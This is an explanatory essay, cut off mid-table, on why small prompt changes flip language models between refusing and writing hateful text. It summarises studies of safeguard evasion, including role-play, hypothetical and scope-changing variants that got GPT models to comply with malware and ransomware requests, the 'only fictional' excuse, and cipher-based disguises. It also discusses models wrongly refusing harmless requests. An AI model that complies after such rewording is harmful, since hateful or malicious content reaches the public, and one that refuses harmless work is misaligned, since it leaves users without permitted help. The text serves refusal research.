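# How small prompt changes turn a language model from harmless to hateful writing, and what this shows about refusal

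## How language models write and how they learn to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models, and people use them to write letters, computer code, lesson plans and poetry. A model that can write a poem about neighbourly goodwill can also write a racist tirade, and most developers train their models to decline requests for the latter. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Changing a few words in the request, or adding one line to the model's standing instructions, is sometimes enough to make the model comply instead of refusing.

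Researchers disagree about whether a language model's refusals are surface-level or semantic. A surface-level refusal depends on wording, tone or format that has no bearing on what the user wants. A semantic refusal depends on what the user is asking for, so it should persist when the user rewords the request.

### Predicting the next word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A short poem takes a few hundred rounds.

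The model usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw, called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The top token's probability rises to about 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 51 percent at a temperature of 2. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the top token.

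This randomness matters for refusals because the opening words of an answer tend to determine the rest. An answer that begins with an apology usually goes on to decline. If a model has a 90 percent chance of opening that way, it will comply in roughly one run in ten, even when the request is identical. So if a person tries two wordings once each and gets a refusal and a poem, the difference may be due to chance alone.

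The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It includes the user's request and, in most products, a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. (OpenAI calls its own text a "system message" and instructions from companies that build on its models a "developer message". "System prompt" covers both here.) The model bases its answer on all of these messages together, so a line that the user never sees can change the answer to the same request. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat product than with no system prompt.

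### From web text to an assistant

The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. By early 2024, the largest models had 100 billion or more. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model terabytes of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the parameters until its predictions fit the text. They typically filter out the worst material beforehand, but some hateful and extremist writing gets through. In Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, the computer scientist Matt Fredrikson described what a model produces after this stage as "plausible internet content", a lot of it inappropriate. A pretrained model also doesn't reliably answer questions. On a web forum, one question often follows another, so the model may respond to a question with more questions.

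Later training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In the most direct method, developers write example conversations in which an assistant follows instructions, and they mix in requests it should turn down, each with a suitable refusal. The model learns to predict these refusals the same way it learned to predict other text.

Preference ratings also let the model learn from its own attempts. The model writes two or more answers to one prompt, a rater picks the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely. When the raters are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because people cannot judge millions of answers, developers usually train a second model to imitate the raters' choices. Raters also need a standard to judge by, which written rules can provide. OpenAI intended the first draft of its rules, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as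 guidelines for the researchers and labellers who produce the training data.

Anthropic has the model do part of this work. In its method, Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers using a document of written principles (Fortune, 2026). Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company also uses the document to make synthetic training data and rank responses.

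Each of these methods should reward the model for refusing a request for a racist tirade. They also have to reward it for helping with harmless requests, because a model rewarded only for refusing would refuse far too often. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it usually happens when the request resembles a harmful one.

### Why refusal has to generalise

Refusal training does not give the model a list of forbidden requests to look up. It shifts the parameters so that declining becomes more likely on the training examples, and everything after that depends on how the shift carries over to requests that nobody wrote down. (Researchers have looked for its trace inside models, including a "refusal direction" in the internal activations.)

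OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the company's models do not fully match its rules, and two of them apply directly to refusal. First, training cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use. Second, a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

A made-up example shows how the second problem could arise. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a thousand requests for hateful text, all of which contain a slur or an openly hostile verb. The harmless requests in the training set contain neither. Two different rules fit this data perfectly: "decline when ugly words appear" and "decline when the user wants contempt for a group". Both rules give the same training score, so the developer cannot use it to tell which rule, or what mixture of the two, the model has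 learned. The developer can find out only by testing the model on new requests, especially polite requests for contempt and harmless requests that contain ugly words.

Developers have tried to push models toward the second kind of rule. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reported that a main reason Anthropic replaced its earlier guidelines was that Claude had struggled to apply them to new situations. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* (2026) says that a model can be guided by clear rules or by judgement that it applies in context. The company told Fortune that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. OpenAI says that deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about the written rules before it answers, helps but is not a complete solution.

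These are statements of method and intent. An explanation in a training document could teach a model to refuse based on meaning, or it could produce a model that explains itself well but still reacts to vocabulary. Finding out which requires outside testing, such as *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules.

### Filters around the model

A user who sees a refusal cannot always tell whether the model wrote it. Many products run separate classifiers, here called filters, on the text going into the model, the text coming out, or both. A filter only scores a passage, and other software acts on the score.

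OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free filter for developers that is only loosely connected to the model that writes the answers. The filter scores each passage from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate, harassment and violence, while the main model "still generates normally". If the application streams the answer word by word, the output scores arrive only after the whole answer has been generated. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers not to treat a score as an automatic block.

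Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that the company's products include real-time safeguards that may block or limit outputs, and that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using automated systems and human review to detect misuse.

The difference between a model and its filter is easiest to see when a company sells one model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card on the forum LessWrong, reports that the two products are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. Filters on an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, caused trouble for outside testers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers using the model's programming interface got an outright refusal when a filter raised a flag. In Anthropic's coding tool, an older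 model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the only notice of the switch was a log entry.

Filters make refusal harder to study, because a test on a commercial product measures the whole system, including any filters. A filter that reacts to vocabulary could make the refusals of a model with good judgement look crude. This problem is probably smaller for hate speech than for some other subjects, at least with Claude, since the two programmes through which Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards concern cybersecurity and the life sciences. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can leave filters out.

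### What developers count as hate speech

The main developers do not share a definition of hateful content, and some of their current usage policies do not define it. OpenAI's fullest account is in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. It bars the model from producing hateful content aimed at groups protected on grounds such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, including slurs, insults and any demeaning or dehumanising language. This is a "root" rule, the highest of OpenAI's levels of authority, so no user or system prompt can override it. OpenAI allows depictions of hateful content for critical, analytical or educational purposes, as long as the answer does not endorse that content.

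The guide to OpenAI's filter has a somewhat different list. It counts a text as hate if the text voices or encourages hatred of people because of their religion, caste, race, ethnicity, nationality, gender, disability or sexual orientation. Hatred of other groups, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which bind customers, have no clause on hate speech in the version in force since 20 November, but they ban harassment, threats and "hate-based violence".

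Anthropic bans inciting or promoting "hateful behavior" but does not define the phrase, though a nearby clause on discrimination lists eight attributes, including caste. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech", also without a definition, and allows educational, documentary, scientific and artistic exceptions. Google defines the term in its *Content and Abuse Program Policy*, but that policy covers posts on a forum for developers. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the chatbot Grok, does not mention hate or hate speech. Its closest provisions concern illegal content, defamation and promoting critical harm to human life.

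A usage policy sets out what customers may do, and a developer can train a model to refuse things the policy never mentions. OpenAI's customer rules, for example, don't mention hate speech, but its model has an absolute rule against it. The lack of a hate speech rule in SpaceXSI's policy is therefore weak evidence about how the company trains Grok. It does mean that outsiders can't use that policy to judge whether an answer is hateful.

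Where a definition of hateful writing exists, it depends largely on the target of the contempt. OpenAI's Model Spec includes two requests for a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn that differ only in their last few words. The model should write the ad that excludes parents, but when the ad excludes people of one race, it should offer a version without the exclusion. The target also matters for insults. A professor who asks for jokes about being short and balding should get them, because users can lift OpenAI's default rule against abuse for traits outside the protected list.

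### Four requests

Both of OpenAI's definitions cover contempt for people because of their religion, as does any ordinary reading of Google's ban, so the following example uses it.

| Request | What the user asks for | What an ideal model does |
|---|---|---|
| A | A poem on unity among a town's religious groups | Writes the poem |
| B | A poem in the same form that expresses contempt for one of those groups | Declines, perhaps with an offer of something else |
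| C | The same thing as B, in other words | Declines, as it did for B |
| D | An explanation of a racist slogan, which the user quotes, for a history lesson | Explains the slogan and why it was harmful |

A and B can differ by only a few words and still call for different answers, so switching from compliance to refusal after a small edit isn't necessarily a fault. A model that reacts to ugly vocabulary would handle this pair correctly, writing A and refusing B. But it would wrongly write C, if C's wording is mild enough, and wrongly refuse D. A test made up only of requests like A and B therefore cannot distinguish surface-level refusal from semantic refusal, however many pairs it contains.

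A model has declined only if it does not write the contemptuous poem. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model disowns extremist views in its first lines and then writes a recruitment pamphlet. OpenAI counts this as a violation despite the disclaimer, and the same would hold for B and C.

C has to be equivalent to B, which is hard to arrange because softer wording can turn it into a milder request. A poem disputing a religion's doctrine is different from one expressing contempt for its followers, and a model that writes the first has not failed. OpenAI draws a similar line for so-called conversion therapy. It says the model should write a paragraph criticising the practice, and it counts a refusal as an error.

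With D, a model cannot check that there is a history lesson. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant can rely only on what it observes in the conversation and rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent. OpenAI's rules partly avoid this problem by judging the answer. If a user asks the assistant to show and explain a piece of dehumanising propaganda, the acceptable reply quotes a line, labels it as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. A reply that repeats the line with a date and no criticism breaks the rule, even though the request is the same.

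## Why one model can write both texts: dual use

The term "dual-use" originally described goods with both civilian and military applications, such as certain chemicals and machine tools. AI developers use it more broadly, and OpenAI, for example, applies it to information that people can use for both good and harm. With language models, the term can refer to an ability or to a text, and the two raise different problems.

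An ability is dual-use if it can serve both good and bad ends. A model would use the same skill with metre and rhyme to write the poem on unity (request A) and the poem of contempt (request B). A text is dual-use if it is acceptable in one use and harmful in another. A bigot's speech may belong in a novel that condemns bigotry, but it is hate speech if someone posts it on a forum as their own opinion. Satire, quotations in history books, and the sample posts that engineers use to train hate-speech detectors are also dual-use.

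If only the ability is dual-use, the requests differ in meaning, so a model with semantic refusal can write A and decline B. But if the text itself is dual-use, two people can ask for the same words in the same way for opposite purposes, and understanding the request better may not help the model tell them apart.

### A precedent from chemistry

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a well-known demonstration of dual use. Their company had a program that proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted medical effect and penalizing predicted toxicity. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they turned the penalty into a reward, so the program used what it had learned about toxicity to find poisons instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it listed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold,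 including known chemical weapons. The team did not make any of the molecules.

Prompting a language model resembles Urbina's case in that the same ability serves harmless and harmful ends, but it differs in most other respects. Urbina's team owned the program and edited its objective, whereas any user can write a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A closer counterpart would be a developer who retrains a model with the raters' preferences reversed. Toxicity was also a single number, so reversing it was a well-defined operation. A prompt gives the model different text to continue rather than reversing a term in a formula, and a poem of contempt is not the numerical opposite of a poem on unity. Finally, someone has to make a listed molecule before it can do harm, whereas a hateful poem is complete as soon as it appears on the screen.

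### Why a fluent model can also write hate

The argument that developers can't make a model good at harmless writing without also making it good at hateful writing has three premises. The first is that writing skill doesn't depend much on topic. Rhyme depends on sound, and repetition, contrast and appeals to a shared identity persuade people of good and bad things alike. A model that can write an anthem praising everyone in a town has most of the skills it needs to write one that praises half the town at the expense of the other half.

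The model also needs the content of the contempt, and the second premise is that its training data supplied this. Few researchers have measured how much hateful text goes into training. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for it in Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens of English text compiled to train the OLMo models. They estimated in August 2026 that about one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech.

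Four language models labelled a random sample of 200,000 documents under three definitions of extremism, one from the UK government and two from researchers. One of the models, Llama 3.3, failed a consistency check because it flagged more documents under a single definition than under all three combined. The most cautious, Gemma 4, flagged 390 documents under the combined definitions, and a recheck with GPT-4o mini kept 217. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then closely read 30 of those 217. Ten were extremist, six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and the other 14 included news reports and angry political writing. Extremist texts and hate speech thus made up about half of the 30, and half of the 217 is roughly 100 documents in 200,000, or one in 2,000.

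Nikolaev and Mattheis call this a lower bound because they could not recheck the documents that the labellers had passed over. They also concede that chance could have affected it considerably. Sixteen texts out of 30 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent, and another expert might have classified some of the texts differently. The rate implies about 2.5 million hateful or extremist documents among the roughly 5 billion in Dolma that aren't computer code. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, Dolma would still contain hundreds of thousands. Commercial developers use their own collections, but much of Dolma comes from widely used web archives, so the premise probably holds for most large models.

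The third premise is that a useful assistant has to model hate to deal with it. People ask chatbots to recognise hateful posts, to rewrite them without the abuse (which some models refuse to do), and to reply to them. In OpenAI's example of a good refusal, the model declines to write a pamphlet recruiting young people to the terrorist group ISIS, but offers to outline how such pamphlets work. For instance, they tell an "us vs. them" story, promise belonging and push for quick action. A model that can give this outline has the knowledge needed to structure the pamphlet.

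Experiments also give this premise some support. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan to the training data of small language models. The more they added, the better the models became at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. They cite an earlier study by Longpre and colleagues (2023) in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at identifying it.

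A language model writes by sampling from its own predictions, so if it can predict how a hateful passage continues, it can also write the continuation. Recognising hate speech isn't enough to show that a system can write it, because a filter that outputs only a score can recognise hate speech without being able to write any.

This suggests that a model that writes well and knows what hate speech looks like needs little extra ability to write it, though the two kinds of fluency are not logically inseparable. Later training may not remove that ability. The research that motivated Li and colleagues found that such training leaves the mechanism behind toxic text in place and only bypasses it.

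### Filtering the training data

The second premise is the obvious one to question, since developers could try to remove hateful text before training. Filtering works well for some kinds of dangerous content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main training data. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the missing material and no worse on unrelated subjects.

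The filtered models' missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tried up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers apply after the main training.

Filtering for toxicity has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones, and they remained vulnerable to attacks through the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works better for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, because a model learns it from a small subset of documents. They suggest that toxicity is instead a propensity,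 which a model can show without precise knowledge.

This is a hypothesis, but it fits what hateful writing consists of. To write a contemptuous poem, a model needs the name of a group, some insults and the habit of generalising about people, all of which are common in ordinary text, whereas explaining how to grow a dangerous virus takes facts that it can't easily work out from the rest of its training data. Some hateful writing depends on specialised knowledge, such as coded phrases and the details of conspiracy theories. Filtering might well make a model worse at this kind of writing, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test this.

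Filtering could even make a model harder to correct. Li and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the training data. They had the models continue statements from ToxiGen, a test set that includes toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100. They repeated the test after trying various corrections. One of these, steering, shifts a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) away from a direction associated with toxicity.

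| Correction | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference ratings | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model before correction but less toxic after every correction in the table, although the difference was tiny for training on example answers. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, more so for the 4chan model. Steering helped most when around 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan.

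Li and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. A model represents features such as toxicity as directions in the space of its activations. It has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers define a feature's entanglement as the largest value of |*v* · *w*|, where *v* is the unit vector for that feature and *w* is the unit vector for any other feature. A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that the feature points in the same or opposite direction as another. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more data containing it. If toxicity is rare in clean data, its direction probably overlaps with unrelated ones, and pushing a model away from toxicity then damages other abilities.

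This is a weaker argument against ordinary filtering than it first looks. The ten percent share of 4chan data is about 200 times the share of hateful and extremist documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for Dolma, which was one in 2,000. Deciding whether to remove those few documents is different from the choice that Li and colleagues studied, and their models were very small by current standards. The 41.4 in the top row may matter more, because a model trained without any 4chan data still came most of the way to the toxicity score of the model trained with plenty of it. Part of that score comes from the test, which invites toxic continuations, and the "clean" training text was not perfectly clean.

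Filtering is also hard in practice. The 16 hateful and extremist texts that Mattheis identified came from 16 different websites, and many were comments on message boards, so blocking a list of notorious sites would miss most of them. Nearly half of the texts flagged by two rounds of automated checks were neither extremist nor hate speech. A filter built on those checks would have removed news reports about terrorism, which a model needs to discuss the subject.

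Even perfect filtering of the training data would not control what users put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. A user can likewise paste in a sample of hateful text for the model to imitate. Filtering may reduce how readily a model produces hateful writing, but developers still need the model to refuse.

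### The same words in different hands

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to write a speech by a bigoted politician for a novel, and someone else sends the same request, word for word, but plans to post the speech online as a real call to action. A language model computes its probabilities from the prompt, so both people have the same chance of getting the speech. Even a model that interpreted requests perfectly couldn't tell them apart, because the two requests mean the same thing and the people differ only in what they do with the speech afterwards. Checking the answer instead of the request wouldn't help either, since both people receive the same answer.

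Deciding whether to answer therefore means setting a policy for everyone who sends that prompt. Suppose a share *p* of them have an acceptable use for the text, with an average benefit of *b*, and the rest cause an average harm of *h*. Answering does more good than refusing if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*. With 99 novelists for every propagandist, refusing is better only if the average harm from a propagandist is more than 99 times the average benefit to a novelist. Nobody knows these numbers for villains' speeches. The harm is probably modest when the propagandist could have written a similar speech unaided, and larger when the model saves them the work of writing thousands.

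A stated purpose gives the model a little more information, but anyone can say they are writing a novel. Nikolaev and Mattheis cite a 2024 study by Bàrbara Molas and Heron Lopez of how far-right users get around chatbots' safeguards. The study takes its title from the excuse that a text is "only fictional".

Developers still have to consider what a user wants the text for. OpenAI wants its models to tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods but refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper, but OpenAI accepts that risk and classes it as misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model. It also wants a model to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem, but refuse the same calculation if the user wants to know how much explosive to buy. The model should not ask users about their intent to decide whether to refuse.

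Two such prompts ask for the same arithmetic, but one reveals a plan to build a bomb, so refusing only that one is not evidence of surface-level refusal. Anyone testing refusals has to decide in advance whether a stated purpose counts as part of the request, as OpenAI evidently thinks it does.

### Published rules on fiction, quotation and analysis

Quotation is the easiest of these cases to write a rule for, because the criticism can appear in the same answer as the quoted words. Fiction fits less well under OpenAI's exception for critical, analytical or educational depictions, which requires "an objective point of view" and doesn't mention fiction. The company's rule on erotica and gore, by contrast, explicitly exempts artistic contexts. A convincing villain's speech takes the villain's point of view and contains no criticism on its own, though a lenient reader could say that the novel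 around it depicts bigotry without endorsing it. Satire is harder still, because it often presents the views it mocks as if they were sincere.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a model may label real posts to help train a hate-speech detector, but it should not write new examples, even for research that looks legitimate. OpenAI lists hateful content among its "sensitive" material, which a model may translate, summarise or classify if the user supplies it. The company reasons that a person who already has a text can do little extra harm with a transformed version. Yet researchers have found machine-written examples useful. ToxiGen, which Li and colleagues used to measure toxicity, is a machine-generated dataset for hate-speech detection.

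Anthropic's Usage Policy, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, restricts how people use the company's products. Its ban on inciting or promoting hateful behaviour has no exception for fiction, quotation or analysis. An exception may be unnecessary, because a novelist who writes a bigot's speech isn't inciting anybody. The policy mentions clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction only to exempt them from a ban on impersonation.

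Anthropic's rule for customers correctly separates the novelist from the propagandist, but a model can't apply it reliably while writing, because the incitement happens later. OpenAI's rule for its model is easier to apply because it mostly concerns the text, which the model can see. But if the model applies that rule strictly, some novelists will get the refusal meant for propagandists.

### Limits on judging a text by its meaning

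In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that even an ideal judge of meaning could not guarantee safe outputs. They use "censorship" for any method that lets permitted text through and replaces the rest, for instance with a refusal. The rules for what is permitted can be syntactic, based on a text's form, such as whether it contains a listed slur, or semantic, based on what the text conveys.

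Their main proof starts from the principle that encrypting a forbidden text does not make it acceptable if the recipient can decrypt it. (OpenAI takes the same view of answers written backwards or in cipher.) Suppose a model can apply any reversible disguise a user describes, and the censor doesn't know which disguises the user can undo. For any innocent-looking output, some disguise would turn a forbidden text into exactly that output. The censor can't tell from the output whether such a disguise was used, so a consistent semantic rule has to permit everything or nothing.

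This is a worst case, and it probably matters less for hate speech than for dangerous instructions. Instructions are useful even if only one person can decode them, while a hateful poem does most of its damage when many people can read it. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that users can combine permitted outputs into forbidden content, which no check on a single output will catch. Similarly, a person can copy a slogan from a model's careful analysis of propaganda and leave out the analysis.

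Both arguments, though not about novels or satire, rely on the fact that a text's harm can depend on what the recipient knows or does, which the text doesn't contain. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the matter as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring can supply evidence that a single prompt lacks. One request for a villain's speech is ambiguous, but it is much less ambiguous when a user asks for 200 of them, all about the same real minority, and never for any other scene in the novel.

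## What counts as a small change, and how a flip is measured

A change to a prompt can be small in wording but large in meaning, or the reverse. People who report that "a few words" made a chatbot hateful are usually describing the wording. Whether the chatbot made a mistake depends on the meaning, so a test of refusal has to measure the two separately and rule out chance as the cause of the different response.

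### Distance in wording and distance in meaning

Edit distance measures how much two texts differ in wording. The edit distance *E*(*x*, *y*) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, counted in words or characters, that turns text *x* into text *y*. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance, *d* = *E*(*x*, *y*) / max(|*x*|, |*y*|), which ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1.

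In the request "Write a poem praising the town's bakers", replacing "praising" with "mocking" changes one word in seven, a distance of about 0.14, and reverses what the user wants. "Compose some verses that celebrate local bakers" asks for nearly the same poem as the original but shares only its last word, so its distance is 6/7, or about 0.86.

Distance in meaning has no such formula. Testers usually ask people or another language model whether two prompts request the same thing. If *k* out of *m* raters say yes, the score for preserved intent is *k*/*m*. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses a finer scale, from 5 for identical intent and information down to 1 for a broken intent, with 3 for a rewording that keeps the intent but makes some detail ambiguous. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests models on questions with known answers, counts a rewording as equivalent if the correct answer stays the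 same and no necessary information is lost. That definition doesn't transfer well to refusals, because refusing is the correct response to both a request for a contemptuous poem and a request for a bomb recipe, even though the requests are very different.

Researchers can't assume that an edit designed to preserve meaning does so. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that makes one small edit at a time, such as a typo, an extra space or a paraphrase. A judge model compared 313 pairs of original and edited texts. It rated the meaning as the same every time when only the formatting had changed, but only 74 percent of the time for word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. The average was 67 percent for all edits meant to preserve meaning and 15 percent for edits that deliberately changed the content. Some of the edits that failed to preserve meaning put a persona or an emotional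 appeal before the request, which the judge reasonably rated as a different message.

Larger edits lost the meaning somewhat more often, with a correlation of −0.37 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between edit distance and the judge's verdict. Tran describes the two measures as nearly independent, which is a slight overstatement, but the correlation is too weak for either measure to replace the other.

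### Four kinds of change

Requests A to D illustrate each kind of change that matters here. Request A is for a poem about unity among a town's religious groups. Request B is for a poem expressing contempt for one of those groups, and request C rewords B. Request D is for an explanation of a racist slogan.

| What changes | Example | Correct behaviour | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few words, and the meaning | A to B | Writes A and declines B | Writes B, or declines A |
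| The wording, but not the meaning | B to C | Declines both | Writes either one |
| The meaning, although both texts contain hostile words | B and D | Declines B and explains the slogan in D | Writes B, or declines D because it looks like B |
| Nothing but the random draw | B, sent many times | Declines every time | Declines on most runs and writes the poem on others |

A model that is able to write what both a harmless prompt A and a hateful prompt B ask for is versatile, and this becomes a safety failure only if it actually complies with B. Suppose a newspaper prints a charming poem next to a vile one and points out that their prompts differ by two words. The vile poem shows that the model failed to refuse B. The small difference between the prompts doesn't make that failure worse, because complying with B would have been just as wrong if nobody had ever sent the model A.

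Comparing B with C or D exposes surface-level refusal. Researchers have built test sets such as XSTest for requests like D. A model that writes both B and C doesn't flip, so a low number of flips is a good sign only if the model mostly refuses harmful requests to begin with.

Random variation between outputs can easily be mistaken for the effect of an edit to the prompt. In December 2022, a writer at the Harvard Library Innovation Lab asked ChatGPT for poems on various subjects and regenerated some of them. The poems about athlete's foot were consistently against it, but those about J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, were about as likely to be for him as against him.

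### Measures of flipping

The simplest measure is the flip rate, which is the share of prompt pairs, each an original and an edited version, on which the model's decision differs. When each original has several variants, the tester can report the share of all variants that flip or the share of originals with at least one flip. With 100 originals and 25 variants of each, 100 flips are 4 percent of the variants but could affect anywhere from 4 to 100 percent of the originals. The share of originals with at least one flip can rise but not fall as the tester adds variants, so it isn't comparable between studies that used different numbers of them.

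Entropy measures how mixed the outcomes are around a single prompt. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers with outcome *i* (say refusal, partial compliance or full compliance), the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. Outcomes that never occur add zero. For 24 refusals and one compliance, the shares are 0.96 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.96 × 0.059 + 0.04 × 4.644, or about 0.24 bits. Twenty-five refusals would give 0 bits, and an even split between two outcomes would give 1 bit.

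A stability index serves a similar purpose to entropy but is simpler to calculate. It is the count of the most common outcome divided by the number of runs, *S* = max(*n*ᵢ)/*N*, so 24 refusals out of 25 score 0.96. Neither measure depends on which outcome is most common, so a model that complied 24 times and refused once would get the same scores. The tester therefore also needs the harmful-response rate, the share of all answers that provide harmful content.

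In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out that the flip rate misses any shift in probability that doesn't change the final decision. If an edit lowers a model's chance of refusing from 95 to 85 percent, the model will comply three times as often. But a tester who runs each version once will see two refusals about 81 percent of the time and record no flip.

### Variants of requests that a model had refused

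Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, applied several of these measures to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Heverin started with 65 requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. They asked for text related to ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), for keyloggers (software that records what a person types), and for other malicious code. Heverin tested 25 variants of each request, from five families. The variants gave the model a role, changed the scope or level of detail, added limits such as asking for a non-operational description, made the request hypothetical, or moved it towards general concepts. Heverin sorted the 3,274 answers by hand and counted any partial or full compliance as a flip.

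| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Partial compliance | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Full compliance | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Original requests with at least one flip | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Flip rate, ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Flip rate, keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Flip rate, other malware code | 0% | 0% |
| Flip rate, everything else | 4.4% | 5.1% |

Both models refused more than 94 percent of the variants, but more than a quarter of the original requests had at least one variant that got through. The flips were concentrated in a minority of requests. If each variant had the same independent 4.37 percent chance of flipping GPT-4o, about 67 percent of requests would have had at least one flip (1 − (1 − 0.0437)²⁵). Instead, GPT-4o's 71 flips came from just 18 requests, about four each, and it refused all 25 variants of the other 47. GPT-4.1's flips were also clustered,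 affecting 31.8 percent of requests, compared with about 74 percent if they had been spread evenly. The median entropy per request was zero for both models.

The kind of material requested predicted flips better than the family of variant did. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was below 0.1 between family and outcome for both models. Heverin concludes that what a user asks for matters more than how they phrase it. But Heverin sorted the requests by keywords in the prompts, so the result may not be evidence of semantic refusal. A model that reacted strongly to words about malicious code and weakly to words about ransom notes could produce the same pattern.

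Heverin intended the variants to preserve the request, but some of them change it. Asking for a general account of how ransom notes work is milder than asking for a finished note, and a model that refuses the note but gives the account may be behaving well. Under Heverin's coding, such an answer could still count as partial compliance. Three of the five families of variants (scope, added limits and abstraction) can change the request in this way.

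The design also had no control group in which each unchanged request ran 25 times. A request that the model refuses 90 percent of the time would probably have passed the initial check, but repeating it 25 times would have about a 93 percent chance of producing at least one compliance. Some of the flips may therefore have come from repeated sampling rather than the new wording.

None of the requests involved hateful writing, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. With ransom notes, as with hateful writing, the text itself does the harm, so the higher flip rate for ransom notes is a reason to test hate speech separately, though hate speech may not flip as often.

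### How often answers flip by chance

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model's decision to refuse or comply changes when the prompt stays the same. Four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Larsen counted a flip if a request received more than one label.

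| Model | Flips in 5 runs at temperature 0 | Flips in 5 runs at temperature 1 | Flips in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
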